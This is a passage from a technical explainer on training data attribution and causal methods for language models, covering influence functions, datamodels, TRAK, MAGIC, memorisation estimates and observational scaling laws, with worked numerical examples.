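Other versions of the experiment varied the data and the procedure. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only how often the teacher had chosen each number. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%, so the effect of the data again depended on the model. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its numbers, those that shared a model with the teacher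 had no consistent advantage. The title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the transfer to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

### The cost of an answer

Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip. A two-by-two table like the company's, with five seeds for each entry, would take 20 such runs, or 400,000 hours, which is about 17 days on 1,000 chips. Each further ingredient with two versions doubles the computing time. Tice and colleagues' models have 6.9 billion parameters and, as they acknowledge, are far less capable than the leading models.

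Researchers save money by changing only part of the training. Changing the last 7% costs about 7% as much as a full run. Nadkarni and colleagues retrained for only 150 to 500 steps at a time, near the beginning of training. Tice and colleagues also tried adding their documents about well-behaved AI in a short extra stage of one billion tokens at the end. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout.

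Changes made late in training are a good way to find out how to improve an existing model, but they can mislead about how the model came to be the way it is. Before post-training, Tice and colleagues' documents had a larger effect when they were added late in training than when they were spread throughout it, even though about a tenth as many were used in the late case. An estimate based on late changes could therefore exaggerate the influence of similar text that the original model was trained on much earlier.

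The other way to save computation is to use smaller models. Chan and colleagues' transformers were small enough to train many times, and most of Lee and colleagues' models for this task had around half a million parameters or fewer. Such experiments can determine whether something is possible. For example, they have shown that a transformer can acquire in-context learning from data that also allows memorisation, and that a preference can pass between models with different starting weights. They can also reveal unsuspected interactions and test whether a proposed cause has any effect. They can't establish how large the effect would be in a much bigger model, because effects can change with scale.

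Retraining becomes impractical when there are many candidate causes, even if each run takes little compute. A bank that wants to know which of its 100,000 records contributes most to the penalty for part-time work would have to remove each record in turn and retrain with several seeds. Using five seeds, for example, would take half a million runs. Those runs would still miss pairs of records that matter only together, and there are almost five billion possible pairs.

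## Estimating the effect of changed training data without retraining

Data attribution methods estimate how a model's behaviour would change if its developers removed some of the training data or gave it more or less weight. They avoid most of the training runs the bank would need to test every record. Some work from one trained model, while others train thousands of models and fit a simple formula to the results.

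### Influence functions

Removing a record is all or nothing, which makes its effect hard to calculate. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used an older idea from statistics, which is to change gradually how much the record counts. Suppose training finds the weights w that minimise the average loss L over n examples. Now add a small extra amount ε of the loss on one example z:

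ŵ(ε) minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, w) + ε L(z, w).

Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to −1/n has the same effect as leaving z out of the data, because the extra term cancels z's share of the average.

At a minimum, the loss has no slope in any direction. Let g be the gradient of z's loss, which lists its slope with respect to each weight, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. When ε changes slightly, the weights have to move so that the total slope stays at zero:

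H · dŵ/dε + g = 0, so dŵ/dε = −H⁻¹g.

Removing z means changing ε by −1/n, so the weights move by about H⁻¹g/n. A measured behaviour m then changes by about

(1/n) ∇m · H⁻¹g,

where ∇m is the gradient of m with respect to the weights. In this product, g reflects how hard the example pulls on the weights, H⁻¹ how easily they move, and ∇m how much the behaviour depends on the movement.

A model with one weight shows how good the approximation is. Suppose a lender predicts how much a customer can repay each month, in hundreds of pounds, by multiplying their income in tens of thousands by w. It has records of four customers:

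| Customer | Income x | Repayment y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 9 |

With the loss ½(wx − y)², the best weight is Σxy/Σx² = 30/10 = 3. D's gradient is (3 × 2 − 9) × 2 = −6, and H is the average of x², or 2.5. The estimated change from leaving out D is therefore ¼ × (−6)/2.5 = −0.6, which would make w 2.4. Retraining on the other three customers gives w = 12/6 = 2, a change of −1. For someone who earns £30,000, the model predicts a repayment of £900 with D in the data. Without D, the predicted repayment is £720 using the estimated weight and £600 after retraining.

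The estimate is too small because H still includes D, who accounts for 40% of the total curvature. One record rarely has such a large share. If the lender had 100 copies of each customer, removing one copy of D would change w by −0.00602, and the estimate would be −0.00600.

For a model with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang calculated the products they needed without writing out H. They tested the method on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has only one minimum, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For the 500 most influential images, the estimates closely matched the results of removing each image and retraining.

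### What the formula approximates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. Neural networks usually have many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined what influence functions approximate in that case. They trained several networks on handwritten digits, deleted one random training example at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with three other quantities. The table shows the correlations:

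| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | Small adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The small adjustment, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, starts from the trained weights ŵ and minimises

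(average departure from current predictions) − (1/n) L(z, w) + (λ/2)‖w − ŵ‖².

The middle term pushes the model to do worse on the deleted example. The other two terms keep its predictions on the training data, and its weights, close to what they were. Influence functions predict the effect of this adjustment well but predict the effect of retraining poorly.

Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch with retraining to three causes. The formula describes a change near the trained weights, whereas retraining starts from scratch. Practical versions add a "damping" term to H to make it invertible, which in effect penalises large changes to the weights. And if the original training stopped early, further training changes the model even when no example is removed. The errors from treating the change as linear and from approximating H⁻¹ were much smaller. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives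 on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) similarly concludes that the formula predicts the effect of briefly fine-tuning on a changed loss, and becomes less accurate as the fine-tuning continues.

Bae and colleagues show that the small adjustment is still useful for finding mislabelled examples. It is less suited to answering the bank's training question. Slightly adjusting a finished model to reduce a record's influence may have a very different effect from never training on that record, particularly if the record affected the early stages of training, when the model was still far from its final weights.

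### Datamodels

A different strategy is to retrain many times but learn about every example from each run. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, worked with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the images. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the output from the training images used:

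output ≈ β₀ + Σ βᵢ, summed over the images i in the training subset.

This formula is called a datamodel. The output was the margin by which the score for the correct class exceeded the highest score for any other class. A penalty on large coefficients kept the formula from fitting noise.

Each image was in about 150,000 of the training subsets and absent from the other 150,000, so there were plenty of runs to estimate its effect from. If Ilyas and colleagues had instead used the 300,000 runs to remove one image at a time, they would have had six runs per image. Training all the models takes about a week on a machine with eight A100 chips, and the same models can be used for any number of test images.

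On new random halves of the data, the correlation between the datamodels' predictions and the actual average margins was above 0.99. The predictions were also accurate when Ilyas and colleagues removed 10 to 1,280 images that were selected rather than random from the full dataset, with a correlation of 0.96 between predicted and actual effects.

Datamodels also make it practical to search for the smallest change to the training data that would reverse an output. The images with the largest coefficients are the candidates for removal, and retraining without them shows whether the output changes. For a fifth of the test images they examined, Ilyas and colleagues estimated that removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training images would cause a mistake. The sets found with the best alternative method they tried contained more than 600 images. A refused applicant could similarly ask which few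 records, if left out of the training data, would have led to a model that approved her.

A datamodel coefficient can differ from the effect of removing one example from the full dataset, because it reflects the example's average effect across random subsets of the data. Suppose a bank's data contains two copies of a record, and either copy is enough to cause a refusal. Removing one copy from the full dataset has no effect. In random halves of the data, each copy matters only when the other is missing, which is about half the time, so each coefficient is about half the effect of removing both. Adding the two coefficients correctly predicts the effect of removing both copies, but each coefficient alone is wrong about removing just one. Single removals correctly show that neither copy is necessary, but adding up their effects wrongly predicts that removing both would change nothing.

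### Scoring the estimates

To compare such methods, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the linear datamodeling score. They take random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training data and train models on each. An attribution method gives every training example i a score τᵢ, and its prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. For one test input, the linear datamodeling score is

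ρ( [F(S₁), …, F(Sₘ)], [τ(S₁), …, τ(Sₘ)] ),

where F(Sⱼ) is the actual output after training on Sⱼ, τ(Sⱼ) is the predicted one, and ρ is the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. The overall score is the average over many test inputs. It is 1 if the method always ranks the subsets correctly and about 0 if it guesses.

Park and colleagues' own method, TRAK, approximates a network near its trained weights by a linear model. That reduces the problem to logistic regression, with each example's gradient as the input. These gradients have as many entries as the network has weights, so TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix that makes them much shorter but roughly preserves the relationships between them. If φ(x) is the shortened gradient for test input x, and Φ contains those of all the training examples, the scores are

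τ(x) = φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀQ.

The matrix (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ replaces H⁻¹, and Q gives more weight to training examples that the model predicts less well. TRAK averages its results over several models trained on different subsets of the data, then shrinks all the scores towards zero, so the smallest become exactly zero.

In Park and colleagues' tests, each subset contained half the training data, and the actual output was an average over five models. The table gives the linear datamodeling score and the computing time in minutes on one A100 chip:

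| Task | TRAK | Influence functions | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.271 in 20 | 0.037 in 20,000 | 0.199 in 2,500 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.416 in 640 | 0.114 in 18,000 | 0.344 in 176,000 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 0.188 in 2,920 | 0.037 in over 100,000 | 0.145 in 525,000 |

The datamodels here used between 5,000 and 30,000 trained models, and Park and colleagues note that datamodels can outperform TRAK with more computation. TRAK has by far the best scores for the amount of computation it uses, but they are still well below 1.

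Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the test. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the score using the expected output over all the randomness of training, which five models estimate only roughly. Park and colleagues got lower scores when they trained one model per subset instead of five. The score also doesn't measure whether predicted effects are the right size. A method that exaggerated every effect tenfold would get the same score as one that predicted them exactly, though the difference would matter to a bank deciding whether to drop 1,000 records.

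### Differentiating through a training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, drop the assumption that training reaches a minimum. They treat it as what it is, a long sequence of small updates to the weights, and calculate how the final result depends on every update. Let cᵢ be how much example i counts, normally 1. By the chain rule,

dm/dcᵢ = Σₜ (effect of the weights after step t on m) × (effect of cᵢ on those weights through step t).

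The computer calculates the derivatives by working backward from the last training step to the first. Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so it saves them at a few steps and reruns parts of the training to recover the rest. The resulting derivatives are exact for that training run. The predicted effect of removing a set of examples is the sum of their derivatives with the sign reversed.

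Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predictions. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, while earlier methods managed about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also got the size of the effects almost exactly right. Its scores fell when the removed share rose to 20%. (None of these figures are comparable with those in the previous table, where the subsets left out half the data and the outputs were averages over several seeds.)

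For one CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on an A100 chip, or three to five times as long as training the model. TRAK takes at least 20 times as long as MAGIC for one image, but hardly any longer for more images. MAGIC has to repeat the whole calculation for each image, so covering all 10,000 test images would take more than three months on the same chip. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a way to handle many test inputs at once.

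MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in how much an example counts makes only a small difference to the derivative. Ordinary training often isn't smooth. Developers can modify the procedure to make it smoother, but then the answer applies to a slightly different procedure. They can also train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the answer then leaves out the effect of the data used in those steps. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that in long runs, the quantity the computer carries backwards from step to step can also grow too large for it to represent.

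### One training run or all of them

The earlier methods mostly aim to predict the average result of retraining with new seeds. MAGIC keeps the seed fixed and predicts what the same run would have produced with other data. These can be very different. Suppose a bank trains a model with five seeds, with and without a certain group of records, and measures the gap in approval rates between full-time and part-time workers. These are invented results, in percentage points:

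| Seed | Gap with the records | Gap without them | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | −4 |

If the bank uses the model from seed 5, the records cause four points of its gap. Their retraining effect, which is the average over seeds, is zero. But removing them would still make a large difference, because the gap would no longer depend on the seed.

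*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating how a change in the data affects the distribution of results over training runs. One can then compare the distributions with and without the change by their means, variances, or Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the results must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the bank's case, the means are equal, the variance falls from 8 to 0, and the Wasserstein distance is about 2.8 points.

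Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found that the choice of measure changed which examples looked important. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. On handwritten digits, they identified training images whose removal would make the results less variable, and these were not the images that most affected the average.

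They also interpret the poor match between influence functions and retraining differently from Bae and colleagues. Removing one example from a large dataset has a tiny effect that random variation between training runs can easily hide, so a low correlation with a few retrained models may reflect noise rather than a bad estimate. They prove that, under certain conditions, the derivative through a long training run approaches the influence-function formula, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat, even if the loss has many minima. Shifting each of many trained models by its own influence estimate can then approximate the distribution of retrained models well, even if it doesn't predict any one of them. The conditions include a learning rate that shrinks towards zero and weights that settle at a minimum, and the experiments used small networks. *Bayesian Influence Functions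 for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends this distributional approach to large language models.

The effect the bank should estimate depends on what it has to decide. If an applicant complains about the model that refused her, the bank should estimate the effect on the training run that produced that model. If the bank is deciding whether to drop the records before it trains next year's model, it doesn't know what effect dropping them will have with the next seed, so it needs the average effect across seeds and the spread. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that perfect predictions for single runs would also give the average effect, since one could average them over many seeds. The average doesn't reveal the effect on a particular run.

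### From one output to a whole model

Most of these experiments concern the output on one test input, but nothing in the mathematics requires that. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes how to calculate the influence of an example on any measurable quantity, such as the average loss on a validation set. For the bank, a suitable quantity would be

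M(w) = (average score of full-time applicants) − (average score of part-time applicants),

taken over a stated reference population. Substituting ∇M for ∇m in the influence formula gives an estimate of how much each training record adds to the gap. It is better to use the model's scores here than its final decisions, because an approval rate changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

Answering one global question of this kind can take less computation than answering many local ones. MAGIC needs a separate calculation for each quantity, and the gap is a single quantity however many applicants it covers. Evaluating the gap for more applicants takes longer, but the computationally intensive pass back through training happens only once. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC in this way for imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from recorded demonstrations. It estimates how giving each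 demonstration more or less weight would affect a measure of the system's performance in the setting where it will operate.

As with other averages, a record's opposite effects on different applicants can cancel in the gap. Separate datamodels for each applicant would reveal them.

A collection of datamodels can also show how two ways of training differ. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, fit datamodels for every test image under both training methods, using the same training images. If u and v are the two lists of coefficients for one test image, each scaled to length 1, the method calculates

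u − (u · v)v,

which is the part of the first method's reliance on the training data that the second doesn't share. It then looks for patterns that recur in these remainders across many test images. A person inspects the images that show a pattern most strongly, guesses which feature they have in common, and tests the guess by adding that feature to other images.

Shah and colleagues compared classifiers of living things trained with and without data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops training images. The method picked out a group of images of spiders on webs. Laying a web pattern over random images raised the average confidence in "spider" by more than ten percentage points in the models trained with augmentation, and by about one point in those trained without it. Augmentation improved accuracy from 81% to 89%, but it also made the models rely more on webs. The researchers also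 found that bird classifiers trained from scratch associated yellow with land birds. Classifiers first trained on ImageNet did not, but they had a slight tendency to associate human faces with land birds.

The final test in each case is an input experiment that would work on any fixed model. Shah and colleagues average it over many models from each training method, which makes the results evidence about two classes of models. They used the datamodels only to choose what to test, so the conclusion about webs doesn't depend on how accurate the datamodels are.

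### Large groups and joint effects

The sum of individual effects can be wrong even when each effect is accurate. With 100 copies of each of the lender's four customers, the estimated effect of removing one copy of D was −0.006, which was nearly exact. For all 100 copies, the sum is −0.6, but the true change is −1. As copies of D are removed, each remaining copy has more influence relative to the rest of the data, and the sum does not include this increase.

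The same thing happens in larger models. Bae and colleagues found that the error from treating the effect as linear rose sharply as they removed more of the data, which is also why MAGIC does worse at 20% than at 1%. One remedy is to include the next term in the approximation. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) found that this improved the estimates for linear models with groups of various sizes and types. Another is the Newton step, which uses the curvature computed from the remaining data instead of all the data. In the lender's case, this gives exactly −1. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) analyses when and why the Newton step is more accurate, but only for convex problems, which exclude most neural networks.

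A correction for curvature doesn't help if the estimate consists of one score per example, because such scores can't show how one example's effect depends on which others are present. The two duplicate records, either of which was enough to cause a refusal, each got a coefficient of one half. Suppose instead that a refusal requires two different records. Each record matters only when the other is present, which is again half the time, so the coefficients are the same. But removing one of these records would prevent the refusal, while removing one of the duplicates would change nothing.

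*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) addresses this with non-linear formulas that predict the result for a whole subset directly. The experiments divide the training data into a small number of groups, such as 8 or 12. Twelve groups give 4,096 possible subsets, and the researchers fitted the formula to 160 new observations. This approach wouldn't be feasible for all pairs among 100,000 records, but it may well be enough for a bank to know how its data from different branches or years interact.

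### Results for large language models

Estimates that avoid retraining would be most valuable for language models, because a single training run can cost so much, but they are also hardest to check for these models. Researchers have applied influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters, but nobody can retrain such a model hundreds of times to calculate a linear datamodeling score. MAGIC's high score for Gemma-2B is for fine-tuning, so it covers the effect of the instruction data but not the effect of the much larger body of text on which Gemma was first trained.

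Tests on language models have given conflicting results. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a standard search method that matches words, does better than gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks and worse on others. Part of the difficulty is that a relevant document need not be influential. A web page that names the capital of France is relevant when a model answers "Paris", but removing it would probably change nothing, because thousands of other pages contain the same fact. The paper uses a benchmark that keeps the training procedure fixed and changes one property of the text at a time, so the researchers know what differs between the models.

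In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the question by training the finished model a little, both towards and away from its own output, and measuring how the loss on each training text changes. They count the texts whose loss changes most as the most influential. The influence formula gives some justification for this. If m is the loss on the output, ∇m · H⁻¹g stays the same when the output and the training text swap places. The method did better than earlier ones on the influence measures that Berdoz and colleagues used. But like the small adjustment that Bae and colleagues describe, it measures how a finished model responds to further training, which may differ from how the model would have developed without a given text.

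The safest use of these estimates is therefore to choose which retraining experiments to run. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this for components in language models. It uses influence functions to find the training data that contributed most to a component, then changes that data and retrains to see whether the component develops differently. A few such runs can test a conclusion that would take far too many runs to reach by retraining alone.

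### What stays fixed

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the training recipe it was computed for. Influence functions and MAGIC rely on derivatives, so they work only for quantities that can change gradually, such as how much a record counts in training. A learning rate can also change gradually, and Ilyas and Engstrom's technique applies in principle to such design choices. But a transformer can't be changed gradually into a recurrent network, and their weights don't correspond, so there is no derivative to calculate.

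The methods also assume that removing some data would leave the rest unchanged, which can be unrealistic. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it had left some records out of its training data in 2020, its model would have approved different people, and its 2021 records would have been different. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) shows that when a learner influences its own later data in this way, replaying the recorded data without one item is in general not enough to determine that item's effect.

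Datamodels don't need derivatives, so they can in principle compare architectures. In the invented example of the company with two architectures, the new data raised the failure rate by 20 points in one and by 1 point in the other. Datamodels for the first architecture could help find the examples responsible for the 20 points, but they wouldn't show that the second was almost unaffected. To find that out, the company would have to train a second large set of models and compare the coefficients, as Shah and colleagues did for different training procedures. Their method works for any pair of learning algorithms, including decision trees, but their main case studies keep the architecture the same and vary the augmentation, the pre-training and the optimiser settings. They found that a tenth as many models gave similar results, so the comparison could take less computation, but it would still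 cover only the two architectures that the company had trained.

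## Observational studies of models that already exist

Researchers often can't retrain a model to see what a change in its training would do, because retraining is too expensive or only the company that built the model has the training data. Economists face a similar problem and handle it in two ways. They look for accidents that gave similar people different treatment, or they compare many dissimilar cases and adjust for the differences they know about. Researchers have tried both methods on language models. The first gives better evidence about causes, but only for narrow questions.

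### The order of the training text

Models in the Pythia family read their training text in a random order, so it was a matter of chance which passages they had seen by any given point. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used this to measure memorisation, which they define as the effect of training on a passage on the model's ability to predict that same passage. Let Y_c(x; g) be the log-probability that the model gives passage x at step c of its training if it trained on x at step g, and let g = ∞ mean that it never did. The quantity they want is

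E[Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞)],

averaged over the passages that the model did train on at step g. Anyone with a saved copy of the model can measure the first term. The second belongs to a training run that never happened.

To estimate it, they use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. The untreated group here is text that the model never trained on. In this invented example, the numbers are average log-probabilities, and a number closer to zero means a better prediction:

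| | Before training on the batch | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in the batch | −50 | −44 | +6 |
| Held-out passages | −54 | −51 | +3 |

The estimated memorisation is 6 − 3 = 3. Looking only at the batch would give 6, which includes the model's general improvement over the same period. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would give 7, because the held-out passages were harder to begin with.

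The key assumption is parallel trends, which means that if the model had not trained on the batch, its predictions for those passages would have improved as much, on average, as its predictions for the held-out ones. Nobody can observe whether this is true, but the random training order makes it plausible. The method also assumes that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. Near-copies earlier in the training data could violate this assumption, so Lesci and colleagues used the Pythia models trained on data without near-duplicates.

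Using each passage as its own baseline also reduces noise. If the before and after scores have a correlation of 0.95 and the groups are the same size, the variance of the estimate is a tenth of what it would be from comparing only the after scores.

The study scored a sample of 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones with 96 saved copies of each model, taken 1,000 steps apart. Larger models memorised more text and retained it for longer. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting memorisation. In the others, memorisation faded and then levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model had seen the text. At the end of the first pass through the data, the models remembered the most recent passages best, and many earlier ones had left no detectable trace. The pattern of memorisation in the model with 12 billion parameters could be predicted from the pattern in the model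 with 410 million.

These are causal estimates for particular models, whereas retraining with many seeds would measure how much a recipe tends to memorise. Lesci and colleagues suggest that models memorise recently seen text better because the learning rate falls towards the end of training, so later updates overwrite less. This explanation has less support than the estimates, because the learning rate and the amount of training already completed change together in every Pythia run, and difference-in-differences can't separate them. Biderman and colleagues had found no effect of a passage's position in the training data on memorisation. Lesci and colleagues think the results differ because the two studies measured memorisation differently.

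The method works because some passages remain untreated. If training on a batch improves the model's predictions of text in general, it does so for treated and untreated passages alike, and the improvement cancels out when the two groups are compared. A bank model's penalty for part-time work can't be studied this way because there is no untreated group. The same weights score every applicant, and any training record could change all the scores. A regulator with saved copies of the model could estimate how well the model memorized its training records, but not which records caused the penalty.

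### Either side of a cutoff

A language model receives text through a tokeniser, which splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model always receives it as one piece during training; otherwise, it might receive "he" and "llo". *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) examines how much including a piece in the vocabulary changes the probability that the model gives to its characters. Simply comparing included pieces with excluded ones would be misleading, because tokenisers include the common ones.

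Byte-pair encoding, a standard way to build a vocabulary, starts with single characters, repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair, and stops at a size chosen in advance, such as 32,000. The 31,990th piece and the 32,010th are therefore about equally common, but only one of them gets in. A regression discontinuity design exploits such cutoffs. Lesci and colleagues fitted the equation

Y = α + β × rank + ψW + error,

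where Y is the average log-probability of a piece's characters, and W is 1 for pieces in the vocabulary and 0 for the others. The slope β allows for the gradual change with rank, and ψ is the jump at the cutoff. To interpret the jump as an effect of inclusion, one has to assume continuity, meaning that average log-probability would otherwise have changed smoothly with rank at that point. This is reasonable if developers choose the size without regard to which pieces fall on either side.

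In a model with 57 million parameters, the estimated log-probability at the cutoff was −7.72 with inclusion and −10.60 without it. This jump of 2.88 means inclusion made the same characters more than 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the jump was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The main estimates used 5,000 pieces around the cutoff. Estimates were unstable with windows narrower than 500 pieces and stabilized with at least 1,000 on each side.

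The jump shrank sharply early in training and then grew, though one might expect it to keep shrinking. A perfect model would show no jump, because the probability of a text doesn't depend on how a program divides it up.

The estimate applies to pieces near the cutoff, although the nearly flat trend on either side suggests that it may hold further away. It does not cover the effect of replacing the whole tokeniser. The study was only partly observational, because Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models. Even the developers of open models such as Pythia and OLMo rarely publish the ranking beyond the cutoff. The design did let them avoid training another model for every piece they wanted to remove.

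Dates can serve as cutoffs too. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) compares a model's performance on problems released before and after the date when its training data ends. A sudden drop suggests that the model saw the earlier problems or their answers. This method works even for models that outsiders can only query, but not for the many benchmarks whose problems were all released at once. It also requires the later problems to be no harder than the earlier ones. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that the drop on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, could disappear when a language model transformed the problems. The absence of a drop is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen the material.

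### Predictions across public models

No natural experiment is available for most questions about training, but thousands of public models now exist with different training recipes. Researchers can record each model's recipe and test scores, and fit a regression to them.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families. A family here is a set of models from one developer that differ mainly in size. Three combinations of the scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone for nearly 80%. If S is a model's list of values on these three combinations, C is the computation used to train it, and E is its error rate on some harder task, their scaling law is

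S ≈ θ log C + ν

log(E / (1 − E)) ≈ β · S + α.

Each family has its own θ and ν, so families can differ in how efficiently they turn computation into ability. The second equation has the same coefficients for every family, so one regression can use all the models.

In the standard test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to the 47 models trained with the least computation and used it to predict the other 30. The law predicted several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models, and was far more accurate than predictions based on computation alone. Ruan and colleagues also published predictions for models that did not yet exist, and later results for 20 new models, including one with 405 billion parameters, supported those predictions.

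In a separate analysis, Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, from the results of clearly weaker models. Scores on a programming test had a large weight in that prediction. Teaching a model to program might make it a better agent, but the weight doesn't show that it would, because a laboratory could raise the score in different ways. It could train the model on more code or on the answers to the test, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect on the model's performance as an agent. Ruan and colleagues don't offer their law as a guide to choices about a model's initial training, and they acknowledge that it doesn't account for leaked test questions.

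In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) predicted models' benchmark scores from their scale, design and training data. They studied 92 transformers, all trained from scratch, with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the numbers of parameters and training tokens, design details such as the number of layers and how the model represents word order, and the shares of web pages, code, books and other sources in the training text. They then used a method based on decision trees to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding the design and data variables to the two measures of scale reduced the average error on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28%. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the error fell from 9.5 percentage points to 6.9.

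The share of code in the training data was one of the most useful predictors. Models with more than about 20–25% code tended to do better at programming and worse at language tasks, and 15–25% seemed a reasonable compromise. Architectural details unrelated to size mattered little. Liu and colleagues identified these patterns with Shapley values, which here divide each of the regression's predictions among the predictors. The values describe how the fitted regression uses its predictors, so they don't show how a language model would change if it were trained differently.

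Research in 2026 has mostly improved the predictions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the histories of public models to forecast their later accuracy. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. Its inputs are earlier accuracy and losses on individual tokens, so even a perfect forecast would not show which ingredient to change.

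Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, combined results for about 5,000 existing models with 2,000 that they tested themselves. For each amount of computation used in initial training, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed after post-training. They then checked whether a curve fitted to older models still worked for newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 2%. On difficult mathematics, too many newer models scored above it, evidently because developers had found better ways to teach mathematics with the same computation. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their curves as limits for the models and methods observed so far.

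### Why different recipes are hard to compare

A laboratory that adopts a new architecture usually changes its data at the same time. Suppose that models trained on filtered text score 60 on some test and models trained on unfiltered text score 50, whatever their architecture:

| | Models with filtered text | Models with unfiltered text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New architecture | 9 | 1 | 59 |
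| Old architecture | 1 | 9 | 51 |

The new architecture appears to add eight points to the score but actually has no effect. The data is a confounder, meaning that it affects the score and is associated with the architecture. Comparing models within each column removes the error, but only if we know which column each model belongs in. If all ten models with the new architecture had used filtered text, and none of the others had, no statistical adjustment could separate the effects of the architecture and the data.

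Developers often don't disclose what text they trained their models on. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by having each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and sorting them by type. For models with known training data, the share of web-like text they wrote had a correlation of 0.92 with the share they had trained on. But what a model writes depends on everything about how it was built. Models that wrote more web-like text were less truthful on one benchmark, and the cause could be the web pages or anything else that affects both a model's style and its truthfulness.

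Public models are also related to one another. Many of the thousands of models in Zhang and colleagues' sample are modified versions of the same few base models, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Liu and colleagues excluded modified versions, but models from one family are still built in mostly the same way. Developers are also more likely to release a model that turned out well, and no check can recover the failed designs that nobody published. Liu and colleagues did check whether noisy results had exaggerated the effects of architecture, and the corrected effects were small, for example 1.5 percentage points for a popular way of representing word order.

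Comparing models within a family avoids some confounding. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematical ability in different languages, uses families with a wide range of sizes, so it can estimate the effect of size while architecture, tokeniser and the mix of training text stay the same. This makes a causal interpretation of the size effect much more credible. Comparing within families doesn't help estimate the effects of architecture or data, which vary mainly between families.

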